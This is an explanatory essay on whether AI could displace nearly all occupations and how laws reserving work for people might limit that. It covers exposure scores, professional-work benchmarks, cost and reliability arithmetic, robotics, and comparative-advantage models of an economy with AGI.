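# Whether AI would displace nearly all occupations, and how far laws reserving work for people would limit it

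## What it would mean for AI to displace nearly all occupations

Automation means using machines to do work that people used to do. Since the Industrial Revolution, machines have taken over particular kinds of work, mostly repetitive ones such as weaving, assembly and bookkeeping, and people have moved into other kinds. Artificial intelligence (AI) may break that pattern, because it can do things that used to need an educated person, such as drafting a contract or writing software. The strongest form of the argument is that machines will eventually do nearly everything people now do for pay.

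Forecasts of how quickly AI will displace jobs differ widely. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out both views and several in between. Laws could also keep people in occupations that machines would otherwise take over, because many fields require a person to do the work, or at least to supervise or sign it.

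Some of this disagreement is about facts. Some of it comes from people using "task", "job" and "displace" for different things.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, divides a pharmacist's work, for example, into tasks, meaning single activities. Virginia Career VIEW's *Pharmacists* page reproduces the list, which has 14 core tasks and 6 supplemental ones. The tasks include reviewing prescriptions for accuracy, advising patients on side effects and storage, ordering stock, keeping records, mixing medicines, teaching interns and contacting insurance companies about bills.

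A job is the bundle of tasks that one worker does, and an occupation is a class of similar jobs. These definitions are close to the official ones in the International Labour Organization's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007). Jobs within an occupation can differ a good deal. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pharmacists* profile, a pharmacist in a chain store dispenses medicines and may give flu shots, a hospital pharmacist may go on rounds with physicians, and a pharmacist at a drug company may design clinical trials. The bureau counted about 335,100 pharmacist jobs in the United States in 2024. Pharmacist is one of 923 occupations in the current O*NET. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) counts 18,796 pairings of an occupation with a task across those occupations.

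Machines take over tasks, and a job is made up of many tasks. A job disappears when too little of its work remains for an employer to pay someone to do it, or when the employer can combine what remains of several jobs into one. An occupation disappears when nearly all of its jobs do. So the claim that AI will displace nearly all occupations is far stronger than the claim that it can do many of the tasks in each. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research of the time in *GPTs are GPTs* and remarked that it would be rare to find any occupation in which AI tools could do nearly all of the work. AI has improved a great deal since, but the distinction still matters. For example, if software does 15 of a pharmacist's 20 tasks, the pharmacy may well still employ a pharmacist.

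### Four claims that often run together

Displacement means that machines do work that people once did, whether or not those people find other work. Augmentation means that a machine increases what a worker can do without replacing her. A program that lists possible drug interactions for a pharmacist to consider augments her. If the program instead clears the prescription without her, it displaces her from that task, though not yet from her job.

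"AI will replace pharmacists" can therefore mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

Displacement can mean that AI is able to do a task. For example, a system given a prescription and a list of the patient's other medicines can spot a dangerous combination as reliably as a pharmacist. This is a claim about capability, and tests can more or less settle it.

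Whether AI is worth using for a task depends on cost. The economist Restrepo (2025) points out in *We Won't be Missed* that even an economy that knew how to replicate all human work by computer might leave some of it to people, because computing capacity is finite and may produce more when used for other work. Besides paying to run an AI system, a pharmacy would have to connect it to patient files, change its own procedures and deal with the system's mistakes. Tawil notes that where errors are serious, someone may still have to check all the output of a model that is right 99 percent of the time.

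Whether workers lose their jobs depends on what other tasks their occupation includes, and on how much more of the service customers buy once it becomes cheaper. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to watch over them. Output per worker rises and employment falls, since people do not buy more groceries because the checkout is automatic. But an occupation can also lose tasks and gain jobs, as may be happening with pharmacists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects weak demand for them in retail, as drugstores consolidate and people fill prescriptions online or by mail. Yet it projects 5 percent more pharmacist jobs in 2034 than in 2024, because hospitals and clinics want them for managing medication and other patient care. That projection could easily be wrong.

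Finally, it can mean that the people who lose these jobs find no other at a living wage. A pharmacist who moves to a teaching post at similar pay has been displaced, perhaps painfully, but is not out of work. The definition specifies a living wage because nearly anyone can find some work if the pay is low enough. Even if human labour will always be worth something, people may not be able to live on what it earns.

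The four do not strictly build on one another. If software halves the time a pharmacist needs for each prescription, and customers want no more prescriptions than before, a pharmacy can manage with fewer pharmacists even though AI cannot do anyone's whole job. Conversely, AI may be able to do a task for years without any employer finding it worth the trouble. Tawil divides the alarmed position into three premises: AI becomes capable of most white-collar tasks, employers adopt it and lay people off as a result, and too few new jobs appear. His second premise combines adoption and layoffs, but an employer can adopt a tool and keep its staff.

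### Routine and non-routine tasks

For some twenty years, economists had a fairly clear answer to which tasks machines could do. Autor, Levy and Murnane gave it in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They started from the fact that computers carry out stored instructions, and called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, as with record-keeping, calculation and repetitive assembly. They called a task non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as code. This drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, an experienced driver cannot explain everything she does in traffic, so no programmer could write a program to do it.

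Crossing this division with the one between manual work and work with information gave them four groups, each with its own prediction.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Information work | Record-keeping, calculation, bank telling: computers substitute for workers | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others: computers strongly complement workers |
| Manual work | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers substitute for workers | Cleaning, truck driving: little effect either way |

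Most professional work falls in the upper right. It looked safe for two reasons, of which the inability of computers to do it was only one. The other was that computers would make the people who did it more valuable. In the model that Autor and colleagues built, the output of the economy is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is non-routine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. Routine workers and computers sit inside the same bracket and simply add up, so either can stand in for the other, and the pay for routine work has to follow the price of computing down. Non-routine labour multiplies the bracket. The more computing there is, the more an extra hour of non-routine work produces. A lawyer who can search every reported case in seconds writes a better brief, and clients still need the lawyer to write it.

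American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the model. Industries that computerized quickly cut back on routine labour and used more non-routine analytic and interactive labour, and this shift appeared among workers at every level of education. The model could account for an estimated 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. The paper left open how long the boundary would hold, stating that non-routine cognitive tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization". The division between routine and non-routine tasks rested on computers needing written rules, but systems trained on examples no longer need such rules for many tasks, including diagnosis and legal writing.

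### Exposure

Without a fixed boundary, researchers turned to rating tasks one at a time to produce an exposure score, which measures how much of an occupation's task list AI could do or help with. The most widely used scores come from Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They counted a task as exposed if access to a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, with no loss of quality. A task scored 1 if the chatbot alone would save that much time, one half if additional software would first have to be built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores.

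Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pharmacist spends a tenth of the week keeping records and three tenths checking prescriptions. A chatbot alone could halve the time spent on records. AI could also halve the time spent checking prescriptions, but only once someone had connected it to the pharmacy's patient files. The rest of the week would stay the same. If tasks are weighted by time, and those that need the connection count half, the pharmacist's exposure is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.25. This score does not distinguish between augmentation and displacement, as Eloundou and colleagues noted in their definition, so it does not show whether employment will rise or fall. Nor does it mean that a quarter of pharmacists will lose their jobs or that AI will do a quarter of the work.

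The weight of one half in that sum is a convention. Full credit for software that does not exist yet would raise the pharmacist's score to 0.40, and no credit would lower it to 0.10. This choice also changes the national figures. By the human ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*, 3 percent of American workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the language model alone, and up to 49 percent had half or more exposed when counting further software and other kinds of generative AI. Mouchel and colleagues, who re-rated every task with seven newer models, concluded that no data can settle how much credit is right. The answer depends on how much unrealized potential one wants to count as exposure today.

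The scores also go out of date. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy studies still rely on ratings from early 2023. They cite a replication in which Yin and colleagues applied the same rubric with three newer AI models as raters and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. Another objection is that task lists tend to leave out judgement, trust and the links between tasks. For example, none of the 20 entries for pharmacists quite describes noticing that a regular customer has become muddled about her pills. Eloundou and colleagues conceded that their analysis would largely fail if such lists represent most occupations badly.

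Exposure gives some indication of whether AI can do or speed up a task, but little of whether anyone will use it. Mouchel and colleagues compared their ratings with records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude, and only 7.6 percent of the tasks they could match showed measurable use. This figure understates the use of AI, since people also work with other systems, and the measure excludes rarely seen tasks and any that the 2023 ratings had put at zero. Still, Eloundou and colleagues had put 47 to 56 percent of all tasks within reach of language models and the software around them, and mismeasurement is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

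### Artificial general intelligence

The highest level of AI capability at issue is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed meaning. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, traces how the term spread from technical papers into general use and changed meaning. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term.

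For a question about occupations, the useful sense of AGI is the economic one, AI that can do all economically useful work, but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and "most" could leave a great many occupations untouched. Restrepo's definition covers all the work that people now do, including physical work, with computers controlling the machinery, but it does not require the systems to do that work better than people, or cheaply. Other economists reserve the term for machines that are more productive than people at every task. All of these definitions describe what machines can do, so someone can accept that AGI has arrived, or soon will, without accepting any claim about jobs.

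### Why an occupation might stay human

There are three reasons people might keep doing work that machines could do. The first is economic, since machine capacity is limited and has other uses, so it may be more efficient to leave some tasks to people even if machines are better at all of them. The second is preference or morality, since customers may want a human, or citizens may think a human ought to decide, however good the machine's result. The third is legal, since a rule may require a human regardless of cost or preference.

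A legal reservation is a rule that requires a human to do, decide, supervise or sign something. For example, an AI system may draft a motion (a written request to a judge), find the precedents and check the citations, but a licensed lawyer must file it on the client's behalf and answer to the court for what it contains. The lawyer would still be required even if the draft were better than anything the lawyer could have written.

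A common form of legal reservation is the occupational licence, a government permission that a person must hold to do a legally defined activity. Every American state requires pharmacists to hold one. Licences and similar rules also complicated the exposure ratings. Eloundou and colleagues found that both their human raters and the AI model tended to have trouble rating tasks where a regulation or norm calls for human oversight, because it is hard to separate whether AI can do such a task from whether it is allowed to.

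A law that reserves work for people applies to a particular act, such as filing a motion or dispensing a drug, and that act can require far fewer people than the work around it once did. One lawyer can file motions that several others would once have spent their time drafting. The pharmacist's task list on O*NET OnLine already allows for something similar, since it describes compounding and dispensing as work that pharmacists either do or oversee.

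## The argument that nearly all paid work could be automated

The argument has to cover every kind of work at once, from law to plumbing. It has four premises.

1. AI will be able to do most cognitive tasks, such as drafting, diagnosing, calculating and advising.
2. Robots guided by AI will be able to do most physical tasks.
3. These machines will be cheap enough for employers to use them.
4. When new tasks appear, machines will soon do those as well.

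The conclusion is that machines could do nearly all the work people now do for pay, and most of the new work that might replace it. This would still be true if laws or customers kept people in some jobs that machines could do. Any one of the premises could be false even if the others were true. For example, if software became highly capable but robots remained clumsy, people would still need human plumbers.

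This argument differs from older warnings about machines in its premise that AI can also do the new work people turn to when their old work is automated. Power looms did the hand-weaver's work more cheaply, but they did not end paid work, because people found other work that looms could not do.

### Who holds the argument

The economist Daniel Susskind argues that machines gradually take on more of the tasks people do, a process he calls task encroachment. The order is hard to predict, and there is no fixed boundary at which machines stop. He thinks economists were wrong to try to draw such boundaries, because technology kept crossing them. The end point would be machines that do every economically useful task more productively than people. This claim is about direction and has no date, so a list of things machines cannot do today does not refute it, which also makes it hard to test. Susskind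 worries, in a line that Tawil quotes, that "there might not be enough demand to provide employment for everyone who wants it," but he does not infer that people would have nothing left to do.

In *Guest essay*, an abridged version of a memo he published in August 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argues that AI differs from earlier technology. Americans took several generations to move from farms to offices, and the new jobs needed human cognition. AI can substitute for that cognition, so he expects that "many jobs will disappear forever." He thinks sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work may be among the first affected, followed by tasks that still need trained workers, such as assessing loan applications and deciding which patients to see first. He considers entry- and mid-level jobs most at risk and expects most of the new jobs to need skills that take many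 years to learn. He writes that AI may not push unemployment as high as in 1933, when about a quarter of Americans were out of work, but that its effects would not pass with the economic cycle.

In the full memo, Gates also predicts that without intervention there will be "far fewer" new jobs than today's total employment, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*. Read literally, this could still leave many people in their current jobs. But Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) reports that he expects AI to outperform people at so much work that retraining will not be enough. He therefore wants society to set some jobs aside as Human Reserved.

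Tawil also quotes the economist Anton Korinek. If the attempt to build AGI succeeds, Korinek does not expect workers to benefit eventually, as they did from the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks it possible that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy." Amodei, who expects large losses of entry-level office jobs within five years, gives his reasons in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In Tawil's summary, Amodei argues that many earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people obvious work around the machine, such as loading raw materials. AI, he argues, has improved within a few years, threatens junior staff in many fields at once, and is quickly losing many of its current weaknesses. He would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs making up for all the losses.

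A slow decade would refute Amodei's timetable and leave Susskind's and Korinek's claims untouched.

### How the routine boundary failed

Autor, Levy and Murnane classed medical diagnosis as a non-routine task, one that computers would help people do but not take over. A doctor cannot state all the rules she uses to recognize an illness, so no programmer could write them down. But this shows only that a computer cannot diagnose the way a doctor does. It might still be able to diagnose in another way.

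Machine learning can automate a task without anyone having to explain how people do it. To train a system to recognize skin cancer, for example, engineers collect many thousands of photographs of skin lesions whose diagnosis is known, often from a biopsy. The system starts with arbitrary internal numbers and uses them to calculate a probability of cancer for each photograph. Whenever the answer is off, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly. After enough rounds, the numbers encode patterns that distinguish cancers from harmless moles. These patterns need not resemble anything a dermatologist looks for.

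Tawil cites research in which AI models did better than people on medical tasks. He also notes that medical systems often succeed in testing and then fall short in the real world.

Diagnosis no longer clearly belongs among the tasks safe from automation, although a test can leave out much of what a doctor does, such as getting a confused patient to describe the pain or feeling an abdomen. In the equation that Autor and colleagues used, at least some of diagnosis has moved out of L_N, the labour that computers make more valuable, and into the bracket where workers and computers are added together because one can replace the other.

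This does not show that machines could do every task. Training works best with many examples and a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A biopsy provides that check for skin cancer, but there is no comparable test of whether an eighty-year-old woman was right to refuse an operation. Susskind thinks machines have just not reached such tasks yet. He may be right, and people who set firm limits on what machines could do have a poor record, but the failure of one such prediction is limited evidence that another will fail.

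### Tests built from paid work

Tests can partly settle whether AI can do most cognitive tasks, and researchers have recently built several from work people are paid to do.

OpenAI built its test, GDPval, around the nine industries that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Within them, it picked the 44 occupations that account for the most pay and consist mainly of knowledge work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks, which take a person about seven hours each. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quotation that meets international health standards. Expert graders compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie.

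Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on work that freelancers have already sold. 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied projects, and 240 projects passed a check for completeness and quality. They include product animations, floor plans, music and web applications. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though long projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

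Other tests grade an AI's work against fixed criteria instead of comparing it with a person's. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* covers long professional workflows in 55 sub-industries, and more than 300 industry experts contributed to it. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* has 120 legal tasks from 24 areas of practice, such as reviewing a target company's contracts before a takeover. A system passes a task only if it meets every criterion and makes no material false statement about the source documents. MBABench 2.0 has 101 tasks in which the AI builds a financial model in a spreadsheet.

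| Test | Best published result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 84.9% wins or ties against professionals (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% of projects acceptable to a client (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | Scale Labs |
| Agents' Last Exam | 38.2% of tasks fully passed (Claude Opus 5.5) | Snorkel AI |
| Harvey LAB-AA | 20.8% of tasks fully passed (Astra for Law 6.2, November 2026) | Artificial Analysis |
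| MBABench 2.0 | 15.8% of tasks passed (GPT-6 Astra) | Snorkel AI |

The gap between the top two rows most likely comes from the kind of work. GDPval tasks mostly end in a document or a spreadsheet, while the freelance projects mostly end in something a client looks at or listens to, where models have been weaker. Differences between the models are not the main cause, since GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9 percent of GDPval comparisons but completed only 6.3 percent of the freelance projects. Project length does not explain the gap either, since the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that success did not fall as projects took people longer.

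Both scores have risen quickly. The best agent completed 2.5 percent of the freelance projects when the index appeared, and Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent less than a year later. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 twice, so today's rate is probably higher. For GDPval, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reruns the tasks on current models, but it ranks the models against each other, not against people. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, leads with a rating of 1866, and Claude Opus 5, from July, has 1730. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 136 points means judges would prefer the newer model's work about 69 percent of the time. That is a large improvement for two months, and slightly older models already did about as well as professionals on these tasks.

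A more serious problem for the premise is that the tests leave out parts of the work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks come with clear instructions and, in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, with only the relevant files. The AI works alone and hands in one result. An employee has to find out what the client wants, search through old folders, and know, for example, that the company never offers discounts in December. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that AI with very high scores would change how people do these jobs, with more time going to planning, delegating and checking, but they don't think even those scores would show that AI can do the jobs from end to end.

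Test designers have tried to close this gap. *APEX-Agents* (Hsia, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and puts files from unrelated projects in the AI's working folders. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* goes further, with 91 tasks spread over four projects that each last several weeks and involve thousands of files. The AI has to find some of the requirements in the source files. But the models do each task in a separate run, without access to the work they handed in the week before.

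*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tests the premise on many small tasks instead of a few large ones. The study took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the O*NET lists and gathered over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. It found that AI mostly improves gradually at nearly all tasks rather than suddenly mastering narrow groups of them. This fits task encroachment rather well. A worker who leaves a job because of AI may find that AI is improving at the next one too, although gradual improvement at least gives some warning. However, the study chose tasks that language models could attempt, so it cannot show how much work they cannot attempt.

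### Reliability and cost

Gates thinks the turning point will come when AI is reliable enough to work without supervision. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026), he argues that companies will then have strong financial reasons to remove the person entirely, and that competitors will have to follow or be undercut.

The legal test shows how far away that may be. Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4 percent of the individual criteria but fully passed only 20.8 percent of the tasks. If a task had 27 independent criteria and the system met each with probability 0.944, it would meet all of them with probability 0.944²⁷, or about 21 percent. Real tasks differ and failures cluster, but small failure rates still add up in most long pieces of work. Invented facts are no longer the main problem for the best systems. Astra for Law made 0.03 material false statements per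 task, or about one in every 33 tasks, so nearly all of its failures came from missing something. Other systems still invent a good deal, and Claude Fable 5.2 made 0.75 material false statements per task.

Many human lawyers would presumably miss a criterion too, so a pass rate of 20.8 percent is not as bad as it sounds. Clients accept such misses or pay a second lawyer to check the work.

The cost of using AI depends on this reliability more than on the price of computing. Let h be the cost of having a person do a task, a the cost of the AI's attempt, c the cost of checking it, and p the chance that the result is usable. If a person has to redo the unusable ones from scratch, then using AI costs on average

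a + c + (1 − p) × h

and this is cheaper than h only if a + c is less than p × h.

For the freelance projects, p is 0.158 and the average price is $633, so p × h is about $100. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, so an attempt that used the whole budget would lose money on average, even if checking were free. A sensible client would do better than this by sending the AI only the kinds of project it is good at. On the legal tasks, by contrast, Astra for Law's attempts cost $7.33 each. If a lawyer would charge $2,000 for the same work (an invented but plausible figure), p × h is $416, and using the AI saves money as long as checking costs less than about $409. This calculation understates the case for using the AI, because a draft that meets 94 percent of the criteria is worth correcting.

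In both examples, computing is already cheap enough, or soon will be if prices keep falling, but paying a person to check is still expensive. Gates's turning point comes when c falls to nearly zero and p approaches 1, so that the employer compares a few dollars with a salary. He notes that the American tax system also favors automation, because employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually write off a robot immediately as a business expense.

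Gates expects the reliability problem to shrink quickly because researchers are creating models that check their own work. The Center for AI Safety found some support for this when it had a second AI agent criticize each freelance project and the first agent revise it, which improved the results. But when the center built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators, the judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent from the people. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why judging is hard. The client wanted images of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that should have produced it was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right software and look at it, which current AI agents do poorly. So checking may become easy sooner for work that a machine can verify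 automatically, such as much software, than for work that someone has to look at.

### Robots and physical work

None of these tests covers physical work. GDPval is limited to occupations that consist mainly of knowledge work, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects with physical labour. Even a perfect score on every test would therefore add little support to the premise about robots.

Industrial robots have done physical work for decades, but in places that engineers arranged so that each part arrives at the same spot facing the same way. Most physical work is less predictable. A plumber opens a wall without knowing what is behind it, and a hotel cleaner finds a different mess in each room. Machine learning offers a way to handle this variety, as it did for diagnosis, because a robot can learn from examples of people doing the job. A photograph in Tawil's paper shows humanoid robots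 in Shaoxing, China, following technicians around to learn their skills.

There are reasons to expect slower progress with physical work than with software. Language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, but there is no comparable record of what hands feel when turning a rusted bolt. Physical mistakes can also be more serious, because a person can delete a bad draft but cannot undo dropping a patient. Tawil notes that reliable self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop for much the same reason, since rare situations kept causing trouble after developers had solved the ordinary ones.

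The same cost logic applies to robots as to office work. Gates imagines a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot costs $8 an hour to own and run, that one technician paid $24 an hour looks after four robots, and that each works at half a person's speed. Robots then cost (8 + 6) ÷ 0.5 = $28 for an hour's worth of human work, so the employer keeps the $20 worker. If the robot still costs $8 an hour but the technician can look after twelve, and each reaches 80 percent of a person's speed, the figure falls to (8 + 2) ÷ 0.8 = $12.50. Susskind gives the real example of robots that fold laundry more productively than people but are too expensive to replace a cleaner.

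Gates's forecast for robots is more modest than his forecast for software. He thinks "smart" robots will begin to compete with people on some physical tasks by the end of the decade, for example in construction and hospitality. That is still far from doing most physical tasks. He also says Americans underestimate the progress because much of the advanced work is in China. He told Axios that the bad effects of AI are imminent, "other than robots". Tawil, setting out the alarmed position, also counts construction and food service workers as probably safe for the immediate future.

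The premise about robots rests mainly on the analogy that a method which worked for language and images will also work for manual tasks. It may well be right in the long run, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that AI can automate cognitive tasks. Someone could therefore expect nearly all office work to be automated within ten years without expecting the same of nursing or roofing.

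### Whether AI would follow people into new work

Even if machines took over most of today's tasks, people could move to new ones, as they did before. The argument therefore holds only if AI learns new tasks about as fast as they appear. Its proponents expect this because a general AI system can take on a new task from a written description. A power loom could only weave, so a factory that wanted to do something else had to buy a different machine.

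Until recently, AI's difficulty with unfamiliar problems was one of the better arguments against the view that nearly all paid work could be automated. In April 2026, Tawil cited poor results on a test called ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that AI's success at coding might be an exception. The test puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments that it has to work out for itself. Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 30.2 percent. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 99.9 percent and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. OpenAI ran its model with some settings of its own, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but poor results on this test are no longer a reason to expect automation to take longer.

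A related objection has held up better. A new employee learns from nearly everything that happens at work, and after a year knows things about the firm that nobody wrote down. The commentator Dwarkesh Patel, whom Tawil cites, argues that AI systems cannot do many jobs well because they do not learn this way from their users' feedback. Some tools partly make up for this, such as OpenAI's coding tool, in which GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work. It is still unclear whether notes are a good enough substitute for a year's experience, and a test like AA-Briefcase cannot show this because models start each task afresh.

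New work could also include jobs that require a human, whatever AI is able to do. If people pay for a yoga teacher because she is human, a better machine does not compete with her. The premise about new tasks concerns only what machines can do, so it does not cover such work.

The effect on workers also depends on how quickly AI catches up with each new occupation. If it takes fifteen years, people can have decent careers in the meantime, but if it takes two, hardly anyone will have finished training. Gates's remark that most new jobs will need skills that take many years to learn is therefore more worrying than it first looks, because if AI catches up quickly, people who lose their jobs won't be able to train for new ones before those are automated too.

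### Why automating most of a job may not eliminate it

All four premises are about tasks, but displacement means the loss of whole jobs. Exposure scores make this difference easy to miss because they rate an occupation's tasks one by one and report the average. A high score may only mean that people get faster. Frey and Osborne's well-known estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk is also easily read as a forecast of job losses. Tawil takes the task-based studies as an upper bound on what AI could automate, but later systems can exceed it by doing things that the raters of 2023 did not foresee.

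The main objection to reasoning from such scores is that the tasks in a job depend on each other, so automating nine tasks out of ten can make the tenth worth more.

Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on each case, one hour on each of ten tasks, and AI takes over all of them except advising the client. Each hour of advice used to be a tenth of the work behind one case. Now it is all the human work there is, and a lawyer can handle ten cases in the time one used to take. Whether the firm needs fewer lawyers depends on how many more cases come in. If the AI costs almost nothing, lawyers' hourly pay stays the same and the price of a case falls in line with the hours, then the price drops to a tenth. With a price elasticity of demand of e, which measures how strongly customers respond to price, the number of cases rises by a factor of 10^e, and the hours of legal work change by a factor of

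10^e ÷ 10 = 10^(e − 1)

When AI does 90 percent of the work, employment stays the same at e = 1, rises by 58 percent at e = 1.2, and falls by 68 percent at e = 0.5. An exposure score would be the same in all three cases.

The tenth task can also become more valuable because machines do the other nine more reliably. Suppose that a mistake in any task ruins the whole case, and that people get each of the other nine right 95 percent of the time. All nine then go well in 63 percent of cases, so if the lawyer's advice, the tenth task, improves from 90 to 95 percent reliable, the share of cases that succeed rises by about 3 percentage points. If machines do the other nine tasks with 99.9 percent reliability, the same improvement adds about 5 points, because good advice is less often wasted on a case that another mistake has ruined. An employer then has more reason to want a good lawyer than before.

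Gates expects software engineering to lose fewer jobs than other fields because lower costs will create new demand, as long as people remain better at some tasks, such as design.

The two sides disagree mainly about that condition. The bundle objection applies to a job only while some necessary task remains that machines cannot do or are not permitted to do. Those who expect machines to keep taking over tasks think the tenth task will simply be the last one automated. If they are right, an occupation might grow for years while AI takes over nine tenths of its work, then shrink abruptly when AI can do the rest. Rising employment among software engineers today would then be weak evidence about whether there will be any in twenty years. The objection is still a serious problem for forecasts that calculate job losses by multiplying exposure scores by the number of workers, because it shows that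 partial automation can either raise or lower employment. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that machines could eventually do nearly everything.

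## The argument that economics leaves work for people

The economic argument is that people will keep some work because computing capacity is limited and may be worth more in other uses. The outlook for how much they would earn from that work is less reassuring.

### Comparative advantage

A producer has a comparative advantage in a task when it gives up less by doing the task than other producers would, even if one of them does it better. The economist David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even when one makes everything more efficiently.

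Suppose an AI system can review 60 contracts or write 6 speeches in an hour, while a person can review 2 contracts or write 1 speech. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 contracts for every speech it writes, while the person gives up only 2. If she spends an hour writing a speech, she frees ten minutes of the AI's time, enough to review 10 more contracts, whereas she could review only 2 herself in that hour. As long as the AI's time is scarce and people want both contract reviews and speeches, leaving her idle is wasteful, and she should write speeches.

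Her earnings depend on the price of the AI's time. If the AI rents for $300 an hour, ten minutes of it cost $50, so she can charge up to $50 for a speech. If the rent falls to $3 an hour, a speech from the AI costs 50 cents, and she cannot charge more than that unless the customer wants a human author. Her comparative advantage is the same in both cases, but she can earn $15 an hour only if the AI rents for at least $90 an hour. At 50 cents an hour, a minimum wage law or the trouble of hiring her would probably end the job.

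The task in which she has the comparative advantage can also change. Suppose the next version of the AI writes 60 speeches an hour and is no faster at contracts. It then gives up 1 contract per speech while she still gives up 2, so she should switch to contracts. Her hour now saves the AI two minutes instead of ten, which at $300 an hour is worth $10. She has changed occupation and lost 80 percent of her pay, even though she is still doing the work in which she has a comparative advantage.

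Lower prices would soften this. If machines make food and clothing much cheaper, 50 cents will buy more than it does now. But housing needs land, which machines cannot make, and data centres may compete with people for land and electricity.

In Susskind's model, people keep a comparative advantage in a shrinking set of tasks as machines improve, and everyone who still works has to crowd into those tasks. Wages can then fall to zero. He notes that more hopeful models depend on the economy continually creating new tasks that suit people.

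### A model of an economy with AGI

Restrepo extends this reasoning from two tasks to a whole economy and works out where it ends up as computing grows. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour that goes into it, Q is the computing capacity ("compute") that goes into it, and α is the compute needed to replicate one worker. If α is 4, four units of compute do what one worker does. If α is infinite, no amount of compute will do. Autor, Levy and Murnane had simply added people and computers together for routine work, and this equation does the same for all work.

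The model assumes that AGI arrives, meaning that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and settles at a level above zero. It also assumes that compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and about 10²¹ now, and cites an estimate that it could reach 10⁵⁴ in the very long run. For physical work, Q also includes the energy the machines use.

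What happens to a kind of work depends on whether the economy can grow without more of it. Bottleneck work has to expand for output to keep growing; otherwise its price would rise without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food, moving goods and doing science. Output can grow indefinitely while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo's tentative examples of supplementary work include crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges.

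The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Suppose people alone did one bottleneck task, such as delivering goods. The number of people is fixed, while compute makes everything else more plentiful. An additional delivery therefore keeps rising in value, but the compute needed to make it stays at α. Eventually the delivery is worth more than anything else that much compute could produce, and machines start making deliveries too.

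This is consistent with Ricardo's theory. People had a comparative advantage in deliveries, but the theory does not imply that both sides specialize completely. In the standard example with two countries and two goods, at least one country specializes, but a much larger country may have to produce both goods because the small one cannot supply enough of either. In an economy with abundant compute, machines correspond to the large country. People still do best by specializing in what is hardest for machines, but machines also do that work.

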